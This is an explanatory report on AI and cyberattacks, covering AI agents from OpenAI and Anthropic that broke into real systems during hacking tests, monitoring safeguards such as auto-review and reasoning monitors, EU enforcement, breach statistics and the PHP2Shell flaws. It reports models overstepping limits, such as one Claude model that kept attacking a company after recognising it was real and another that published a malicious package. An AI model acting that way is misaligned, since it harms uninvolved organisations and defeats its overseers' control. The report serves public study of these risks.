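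OpenAI also ran new experiments with the standard instructions and software of Codex, its programming agent. This setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. The remaining risk still matters when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, up to seven would still have attacked it.

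In "auto-review", another model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Because auto-review looks at what the agent does, it could also catch an agent that had started with a harmless request. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, but it only helps those who use it.

OpenAI's claim has little outside support. METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards work, though its researchers wrote in a footnote that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. They did not test this, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI's evidence is also retrospective, since its researchers already knew what the agents had done.

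OpenAI also says it now monitors the written reasoning of models during training and testing in its own research systems, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and decided that they did not need to stop the test. After a severe alert, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses the failure in June more directly than better detection does.

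Safeguards also hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, which blocked its requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program.

### Three break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organizations, the earliest in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

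All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, the security company whose results on GPT-6 Astra appear earlier. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude did not have to break out. As in OpenAI's tests, the models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

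| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's credentials | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
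| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes how they began, because Anthropic's own prompt had given Claude reason to assume that the systems it reached were part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognizing that the company was real. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also went to great lengths to publish its package, even trying to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic said that this fell short of ideal behavior.

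The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism, but the company acknowledged that three unplanned incidents with different targets are too few to show a trend. It also wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all this behavior. When it published the account, it was discussing an outside review with METR.

The techniques were simple, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities. The affected organizations, including a security company, had not noticed the attacks, although Hugging Face caught a larger, noisy one within days. Most of the simulated networks described earlier have no defenders, so these cases provide some of the missing evidence about whether defenders notice an attack. Six runs are too few to show how often they would miss one.

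### The European Commission's response

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to follow rules on transparency and risk reduction. On 2 August, less than three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) linked the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

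In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins and asked whether the incidents had affected any organization in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

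The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the law allows this. The exemption seems to fit OpenAI's internal prototype better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial product. If it covers both, the Commission will have little power over hacking tests, in which developers deliberately run their most capable models with fewer safeguards.

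## How much harm has followed, and how much of it is due to AI?

People have used AI in real intrusions, and AI agents have broken into companies without anyone asking them to. The extra harm this has caused is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without AI.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into 12 companies in a year, and could have broken into 9 of them without it. The model played a part in 12 break-ins but added only 3. Suppose also that other companies use AI to fix their software that year, and that this prevents 5 break-ins by other people. There are then 2 fewer break-ins than there would have been without AI, even though AI was used in 12.

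Threat reports mostly show that attackers used AI. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to show that AI made an attacker more capable, or that total damage rose.

### The same attacker without AI

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic judged how much AI helped attackers by the speed, scale and depth of each attack, since it could not observe the same attackers working without AI. These measures describe only the attacks that took place. Anthropic wrote that similar campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed estimate by professional investigators, but they had no similar group working without AI to check it against.

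Speed is also an imperfect guide to harm. Stealing the same data faster does more harm only if the attacker uses the time saved to attack someone else, or finishes before the victim would have noticed.

The answer also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Someone studying how AI in general has changed crime should compare the attacker with one who has no AI. A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with the other models an attacker could get, as Anthropic did when it argued that Fable 5 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8. AI can therefore contribute a lot to an attack even when any one model adds almost nothing over the others available.

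The human uplift experiments described earlier include a comparison group, but they measure how well people perform set tasks, not how many more companies get hacked. The large breach statistics count real victims, but they only compare one year with the next.

### Breaches up to October 2025

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) provides some of the broadest figures. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

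| Measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with abused credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Breaches that began with phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Breaches involving ransomware | 44% | 48% |
| Median ransom paid | $150,000 | $139,875 |
| Known exploited vulnerabilities that organizations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
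| Median time to fix one completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of them an organization had to fix | 11 | 16 |

The last three rows cover vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, as catalogued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Verizon analyzed more breaches than ever before, but this doesn't show that more breaches occurred, because it also had more contributors and collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. The bulk data may have affected the percentages too, because a campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of organizations adds hundreds of breaches that began the same way. Part of the fall in abused credentials is due to Verizon's decision to count pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, as a separate starting point. Without that change, 16% of breaches would have started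 with abused credentials.

The median ransom payment fell by about 7%, and 69% of ransomware victims paid nothing, so these figures don't suggest that crime became more profitable per victim. But ransoms are only part of the damage, since a hospital that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work.

People most readily blame AI for the increase in exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) stated that AI was shrinking the time defenders have to respond "from months to mere hours", but gave no figures for this. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attributed the increase more to organizations falling behind on patching than to AI. Their explanation seems better supported, because the patching figures got much worse and the data end more than five months before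 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

The phishing figures are more informative about AI's effect, because attackers were already using AI heavily for phishing. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned, largely the same ones that Guru and colleagues analyzed. When these attackers used Claude to help them get into networks, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. A year earlier, Verizon had found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet phishing's share of breaches barely changed. Verizon suggested that AI may help less experienced groups write decent English without fooling more employees.

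A steady share would still mean more such breaches if the total number of breaches grew. Verizon also leaves out fraud against individuals, where better-written messages may have mattered more. Still, a steady share is what one would expect if AI mainly saves phishers work without making their messages more convincing.

### Old weaknesses at a lower price

Most intrusions no longer begin with a stolen password, according to Verizon's figures. This contradicts a popular version of the sceptics' argument that AI has changed little about how organizations get hacked. But stolen credentials still matter at later stages, and attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. Attackers already inside a system also often need no software flaw to gain more control over it. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's finding that 83% of incidents in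 which attackers gained extra permissions did not involve exploiting a vulnerability.

The attackers Anthropic banned also mostly asked for help with familiar techniques. For the typical technique in the data, Verizon found 55 known hacking tools or malicious programs that already used it. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with no more than one such tool or program. Less than 1% of the 793 accounts were high or critical risk under Anthropic's ratings. No attack made public so far has come close to causing the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI calls severe.

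The usual reply is that attackers can do more damage with old techniques once those techniques become cheaper. Suppose that trying to break into a small company through an old, unfixed flaw costs a gang $2,000 in labor, works one time in 20 and brings in $20,000 when it does. The average attempt brings in $1,000, less than it costs, so the gang doesn't bother. If AI cuts the labor to $200, the gang makes an average profit of $800 per attempt with the same technique and the same odds. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lack of new techniques is weak reassurance. Verizon also warned that mass-producing even simple techniques could widen the gap between organizations that can afford good security and those that can't.

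One sign of this effect would be attackers returning more often to flaws they had stopped exploiting. Verizon used six years of data on about 1,000 vulnerabilities to estimate how likely such a return was. The probability fell by roughly half after 30 days, by half again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After about a year, the flaw was no more likely to be attacked than one nobody had ever exploited. Verizon thinks this happens partly because attackers can develop and maintain only so many exploits at a time, and it noted that AI could remove that limit. Attackers already make heavy use of older flaws, since 80% of the flaws in the CISA catalogue that they exploited almost every day had been registered before 2024.

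The reply therefore describes a plausible mechanism, but Verizon's data on breaches end too early to show whether that mechanism has raised total damage. The data support the sceptics' claim about techniques in 2025 but provide very little evidence about the models that could write browser exploits in 2026.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 many people expected mass attacks made possible by AI to begin soon. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, issued an emergency release to fix two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

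The history of one of the flaws is unusually close to a comparison with and without AI. A security audit found it in 2024, but nobody knew how to use it to run code. The maintainers disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported from the PHP Foundation's account that the flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies. Researchers at the security firm Calif had used AI to develop working exploits. The flaw was the same in both years, so the search for an exploit had improved in some way. AI was probably a large part of that improvement, although Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, also credits the new group of researchers.

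Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws from 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Attackers had little success at first. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that no attempt had worked as of 23 October and that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos retracted a report of a successful attack.

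That assessment was soon out of date. On 25 October the Israeli security firm Dream observed an attack in which a suspected China-linked group took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the group also stole credentials. The group had narrowed thousands of possible targets to 240, so if it tried them all, about one attempt in ten succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers also reached password data and two-factor login secrets at a European government body.

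Both attacks showed signs of AI use. In the larger one, Dream found Claude Code on the attackers' infrastructure, along with a hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This is good evidence that the group used AI, but it doesn't show that the group needed it. Dream thought the group had developed its own exploit and tailored it to one manufacturer's firewalls, which suggests that the attackers were already skilled. AI may have helped most by letting them work faster, because many systems were still vulnerable four days after the fixes came out.

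The feared wave of mass attacks did not come in October. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that it had largely been averted, and credited the months the researchers and maintainers had spent working privately with the largest web hosts to install fixes before the public announcement. The flaws were also hard to exploit. On 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted, which suggests that attackers had not taken over a large part of the web.

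It is difficult to tell from the emergency whether the warnings were wrong, because when people prepare for an attack and it fails, their preparations may be the reason. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, which prevented some attacks but also cut off the sites' users. That disruption is part of the harm the episode caused, even where no attack would have succeeded.

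Whittaker raised two possible explanations for the early attempts Amazon saw: somebody may have stolen the details from the people preparing the fix, or attackers may have found the flaws independently. If somebody stole the details, the search for flaws helped cause the attacks it was meant to prevent, but if attackers found the flaws independently, the researchers who used AI probably prevented a much worse attack. It isn't publicly known which happened.

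### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. Although many people suspected AI, the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, the Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage.

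The outages therefore shouldn't count as harm from AI-enabled hacking. At least one may count as harm from defending against it, because the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Rushed patching leaves less time to check that a fix won't break something else. Counting only successful attacks would leave out this kind of damage, but attributing every outage during a rush of patching to AI would greatly exaggerate it.

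### Can defenders keep up?

When a defender finds a flaw first and fixes it, nobody can use it against an updated system. This is the main reason to expect AI to help defenders in the long run. But the fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from it how to attack everyone else. Researchers' use of AI to find the PHP flaws may have made organizations that patch within a day safer, but left those that take two months less safe than when nobody knew how to exploit the flaws.

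Verizon's data suggest that many organizations were closer to the second description even before the models of 2026. One of its partners tracked every instance of a flaw in the CISA catalogue on the systems it scanned, for roughly the same number of organizations each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
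| Fixed within 28 days | About 216 million | About 343 million |
| Still open after 28 days, in number | About 80 million | About 185 million |

Defenders fixed about 59% more instances within four weeks than they had the year before, but they still fell behind because the number they had to fix rose by 78%. The problem was capacity rather than effort. Verizon also found signs of a limit in the first week. In each of the four years it compared, 60 to 70% of instances were still open after seven days, however much organizations spent on tools and procedures.

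The attackers in Dream's case needed four days. Large web hosts probably patched much faster than Verizon's averages suggest, because they got the fixes early. Owners of other equipment had less help. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) lists fixes for four recent versions of PHP. The firewalls in Dream's case used an older version, so their owners probably had to wait for the manufacturer to provide a fix.

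AI could help by writing and testing fixes as well as finding flaws. In Verizon's data on software companies with well-developed procedures, developers typically took six to seven months to fix half the flaws of the most common kinds in their own code. Verizon expected AI to help but had no data yet on how well it worked.

People still have to decide which fixes to accept, and the PHP flaw from 2024 went unfixed for two years largely because they could not agree on a fix. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of that team, describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers who read every report and try to reproduce the problem before they give a verdict. Whittaker noted that the number of reports is rising while the number of contributors has stayed about the same. More flaws also surfaced after the October release. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell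 Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that could let attackers in by a similar route.

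## Is cyber the first domain where a claim of inability failed in real use?

Whether hacking was the first domain where a claim of inability failed depends on what counts as failure. Suppose a developer says that its model can't help anyone take over a power company's control systems, and so can't endanger the electricity supply. People could say the claim failed if the developer stopped making it because a newer model did too well in testing, if an attacker used the released model to take over such a system but left the power on, or if the attacker blacked out a city.

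A developer withdraws a claim of inability when it can no longer say the same of its newest models. An attacker refutes a claim by using a released model to do what the developer said the model couldn't do. The excluded harm occurs when the damage reaches the level the claim ruled out.

Withdrawal is the least alarming way for an inability claim to end, because it is the intended one. OpenAI withdrew its hacking claim in stages. It treated a model as High in February 2026, and in August it said it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Anthropic has withdrawn the claim for its strongest models, but still justifies lighter safeguards on other models by their weaker hacking skills.

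No publicly known attack has caused the harm that the claims ruled out. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic estimated that an attack on a large company typically causes a few million to tens of millions of dollars in damage. If GTG-1002 broke into five organizations, a number chosen only for illustration, and each lost $100 million, the total would be $500 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions, at least 400 times as much. This total leaves out the value of stolen secrets to a foreign state, which is hard to estimate.

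Harm on that scale could also build up without anyone noticing. Anthropic estimated the direct cost of all cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If the true figure is $500 billion, a 40% increase would add $200 billion, spread over thousands of ordinary attacks. With an estimate that rough, nobody could be sure of detecting the increase, let alone tracing it to AI.

That leaves refutation, where the answer is much less clear.

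### The order of events

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Reports "early warning" signs from its hacking tests | Says its models can't yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards |
| May 2025 | Releases Opus 4 with extra biology safeguards and a reassuring conclusion about hacking | |
| June 2025 | Identifies the "vibe hacking" extortion case | Warns that its models are approaching High in biology |
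| July 2025 | Says models are advancing toward human-level hacking in some scenarios | Releases a model that it rates High in biology |
| August 2025 | Releases Opus 4.1 and discloses the extortion case | Rates GPT-5 below High for hacking |
| Mid-September 2025 | Detects GTG-1002 | |
| 29 September 2025 | Reports testers' view that Sonnet 4.5 can't run mostly autonomous operations | |
| November 2025 | Discloses GTG-1002 | Expects its models to reach High for hacking soon |
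| 10 December 2025 | | Says it will plan as though each new model could reach High |
| February 2026 | | Treats a model as High for hacking for the first time |

GTG-1002 misused Claude about 12 weeks before OpenAI's December warning and nearly five months before OpenAI's first High rating. But OpenAI was rating its own models, so a break-in with Claude can't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5. OpenAI also based its December warning on its own test scores and did not mention the Claude campaign.

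The useful comparison is between what Anthropic had said about Claude and what attackers did with it. In its November report, Anthropic dated its findings about the extortionist to June, so it already knew of one serious case when it released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

### What Anthropic had said, and what the attackers did

In May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did not have catastrophically risky hacking abilities. One scenario it worried about was a model "significantly parallelizing the operations of elite-level actors", possibly with attack software designed by experts. A few months later, GTG-1002, a well-resourced state group, did something very similar when it used its own framework to attack about 30 organizations. But Anthropic had in mind attacks that could cause an economic catastrophe, and this campaign did not come close to that much damage.

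The test results in the same system card were less reassuring than its conclusion. Anthropic used nine challenges on exploiting software running on a remote server, which it called "effective rule-out evaluations". It reasoned that a model without these skills would be unlikely to run attacks by itself or to help experts much. Opus 4 solved five of the nine and Sonnet 4 solved three. Solving about half of the challenges does not rule out a model's ability to help experts, and Anthropic did not say that it did.

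Opus 4 also solved two of the four challenges that involved several networked machines. Anthropic thought that this kind of independent exploration "could meaningfully augment expert capabilities". With Incalmo, the software that handles the low-level details of an attack, Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three simulated networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already stolen all the data from two of them. A careful reader could have predicted from these results that Claude would be very useful to a skilled group with similar software.

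Anthropic's statement of 29 September is harder to defend. The company reported that Sonnet 4.5 seemed "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". About six weeks later, it wrote that GTG-1002 had used Claude to carry out intrusions "largely autonomously". The attackers must have been using an older model, because Anthropic detected them before it released Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 did better than older models on almost every hacking test, so presumably it could also run operations largely autonomously.

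Anthropic could reply that the two statements describe different things. In the simulated networks, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 an ordinary command line and left it to work alone, while GTG-1002 gave Claude a purpose-built framework and people to approve its main steps. This is a reasonable defense of the statement as a description of the model by itself, but a poor one of the statement as evidence of safety, because attackers don't have to use a model by itself. Goemans and colleagues had asked evaluators to add tools and scaffolding for this reason when the attacker is sophisticated.

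The case for calling this a refutation is therefore fairly strong. Claude got into real networks, moved through them and took data. Anthropic had treated Claude's earlier failure to do this in simulated networks as reassuring.

### Reasons to say that no claim failed

The campaign could not show that Claude had crossed a formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic had not set one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May set thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It put hacking on a separate list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, because the right threshold was "not clear at present". The Frontier Model Forum later reproduced this list's description of dangerous hacking ability in its table. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release,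 and consider giving some users more access than others. So Anthropic did not break its policy by releasing the models without extra safeguards against hacking.

But a conclusion can be wrong even if no policy depends on it. Hacking, which had no threshold, also lacked a useful protection. In domains with thresholds, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below them or act as though it had crossed them. If the same rule had applied to hacking, the results for Opus 4 might have forced a decision in May, four months before the campaign.

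People also chose the targets and approved the key steps, so the attack doesn't disprove a claim that Claude can't run one alone. Their involvement is much weaker support for a claim that Claude can't give attackers much help, because attackers who get help still do some of the work themselves. Anthropic had made a similar point in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, writing that a model might need to produce only "a smaller proportion of an attack" to make a difference to a state group.

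The best argument for "no" is that Anthropic's formal conclusions in May and September were about catastrophes, and GTG-1002 did not cause one. Taken literally, those conclusions still hold. But Anthropic had supported its September conclusion with a narrower statement about autonomy, which the attackers came close to refuting and, on a natural reading, did refute.

The Hugging Face break-in does little to change this. The only released model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had a High rating, so OpenAI had not claimed it was incapable of serious hacking.

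### Developers withdrew their claims about biology first

If a claim of inability fails when a developer withdraws it, biology came before hacking. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which it later described as "a precautionary measure". OpenAI warned in June that its models could reach its High rating for biology, and in July it released a model with that rating, about seven months before it released one rated High for hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes several developers adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

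These developers acted because their tests could no longer support the claim of inability, not because they knew of a biological attack. In hacking, attackers had used Claude against dozens of organizations before either company treated a model as dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The difference is partly because Anthropic's rules had a threshold for biology and none for hacking. It also makes sense to be more cautious about a weapon that could start a pandemic than about another way to steal data.

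Anthropic withdrew its biological claim in steps. In 2025 it stopped assuming that its best model couldn't help novices, but its tests still indicated that the model was well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. It had released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biological questions.

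The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern were evading its access controls, not that a biological attack with Claude's help was imminent.

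One case comes close to testing the older claim. A researcher planning work on a dangerous strain of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly "clerical assistance" with analyzing data and designing studies.

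If that judgement is right, the case supports the claim that such models could not meaningfully help an expert. But designing studies sounds like more than clerical work, and outsiders can't check how useful the help was, so the case neither disproves the claim nor strongly supports it.

In another case, a customer of an unauthorized reseller spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus. The case raises questions about safeguards, but it doesn't refute a claim of inability, because Anthropic no longer makes that claim about its newest models.

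A refutation in biology would also be harder to recognize. An intrusion leaves a victim and usually some traces on a server, but someone who gets dangerous help with biology may leave only a conversation that looks like ordinary science. Anthropic noted that some researchers may not even know what their work is for. In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The lack of a known refutation is therefore weaker support for a claim of inability in biology than it would be in hacking.

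### Fraud and influence operations

Criminals and propagandists were misusing AI well before GTG-1002. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described AI-generated media in political manipulation and automated, personalised phishing. But misuse can show that a claim of inability was wrong only if a developer had made that claim.

The developers' published policies contain no claim that their models couldn't help with fraud. Anthropic left fraud and misinformation to its Usage Policy, which prohibits customers from using Claude for them. That prohibition would be unnecessary if Claude couldn't do either. Such a claim would also have been hard to defend, because writing friendly, convincing messages is one of the main things chatbots are for.

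A later case shows how little special skill such operations take. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and used it to pose as invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people for the video calls, which Claude couldn't do. Anthropic saw no new technique in the operation, and it had never said that Claude couldn't hold such conversations.

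Influence operations are harder to judge, because OpenAI used to rate how persuasive its models were. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI classified the model, before any safeguards, as "borderline medium risk for persuasion" and low risk in every other category. This rating was the closest thing to a claim of inability about influence, though OpenAI was claiming that the model's power to persuade was limited, not that propagandists couldn't use it.

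Propagandists used OpenAI's models, but that doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because a model can write thousands of fake posts that change nobody's mind. To refute the rating, researchers would have to measure the effect on readers, not just count accounts or posts.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, planning to rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader social or regulatory issue. Anthropic had also left persuasion out of the commitments in its policy, because it thought the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". OpenAI later listed influence operations and election interference as risks under "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

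Conventional weapons follow the same pattern as fraud. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to develop software for attack drones, but the company's 2025 policy had set no threshold for such weapons.

| Domain | Did developers withdraw an inability claim? | Did misuse refute one? | Did the excluded harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes, OpenAI from February 2026, Anthropic in part | Arguably, in September 2025 | Not in any known attack |
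| Biology | Yes, from May 2025 | No known case | No known case |
| Influence operations | OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fraud | There was no clear claim to withdraw | No | The developers had excluded none |

Hacking is thus the first of these domains with a serious case that real use refuted a developer's claim of inability. It was not the first in which attackers misused models, or the first in which developers had to stop relying on their models' inability to do harm.

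### Did the tests give warning before the attackers did?

Anthropic reported early warning signs in March 2025, three months before it identified the extortion case and six months before it detected GTG-1002. In July it described the period as "crucial" for AI and cybersecurity.

Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, so the test results did not change what the company had to do, and it ran only some of its hacking tests on Opus 4.1 in August. The company failed more in deciding in advance which results would be bad enough to act on than in measuring Claude's ability.

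OpenAI also had warning from its tests. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose sharply between August and November 2025, and by then it had not reported an attack using its models comparable to GTG-1002. There may have been one that OpenAI missed or chose not to publish.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, had identified a different problem with OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. The threshold required a model to automate operations, but the post argued that models might "massively boost humans" before they could automate anything. Much of the misuse that followed fit that description, and OpenAI's broader wording in December partly addressed the problem.

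Better tests would help, but they can't make inability claims safe to rely on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

### Was the failure mild enough to learn from?

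The same April post called misuse of hacking and biological abilities "relatively low-stakes" when a company keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. The post argued that small-scale misuse would probably happen first, and that somebody would notice it before anyone managed large-scale misuse.

GTG-1002 fits this prediction quite well. Anthropic caught the campaign early, most of the attempted break-ins failed, and there was no known catastrophe. The company then improved its classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Developers now publish much more about how attackers use their models, which gives others a chance to learn.

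There are reasons to be less optimistic. Attackers learned from the same period too, and by September 2026 Anthropic was finding state groups, criminals and a lone activist who worked in much the same way as GTG-1002. The post's author was relatively relaxed because a model could be withdrawn, but Anthropic banned accounts and did not announce that it had withdrawn the model. Goemans and colleagues had warned that developers would have strong incentives not to withdraw models. Withdrawal is also impossible for open-weight models.

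Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if the severe harms would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. It also warned that developers may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". If OpenAI is right about these harms, developers can't count on learning about the worst attacks from the attacks themselves. They need milder failures to come first and to be similar enough to learn from.

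Developers can probably learn from early attempts in long campaigns that people direct, because a group that wants to rob or spy on hundreds of organizations has to make many requests over days or weeks. But an attacker could develop a self-spreading exploit for widely used software privately and release it once. Anthropic learned a lot from GTG-1002's espionage campaign about catching similar campaigns, but much less about stopping that kind of exploit.
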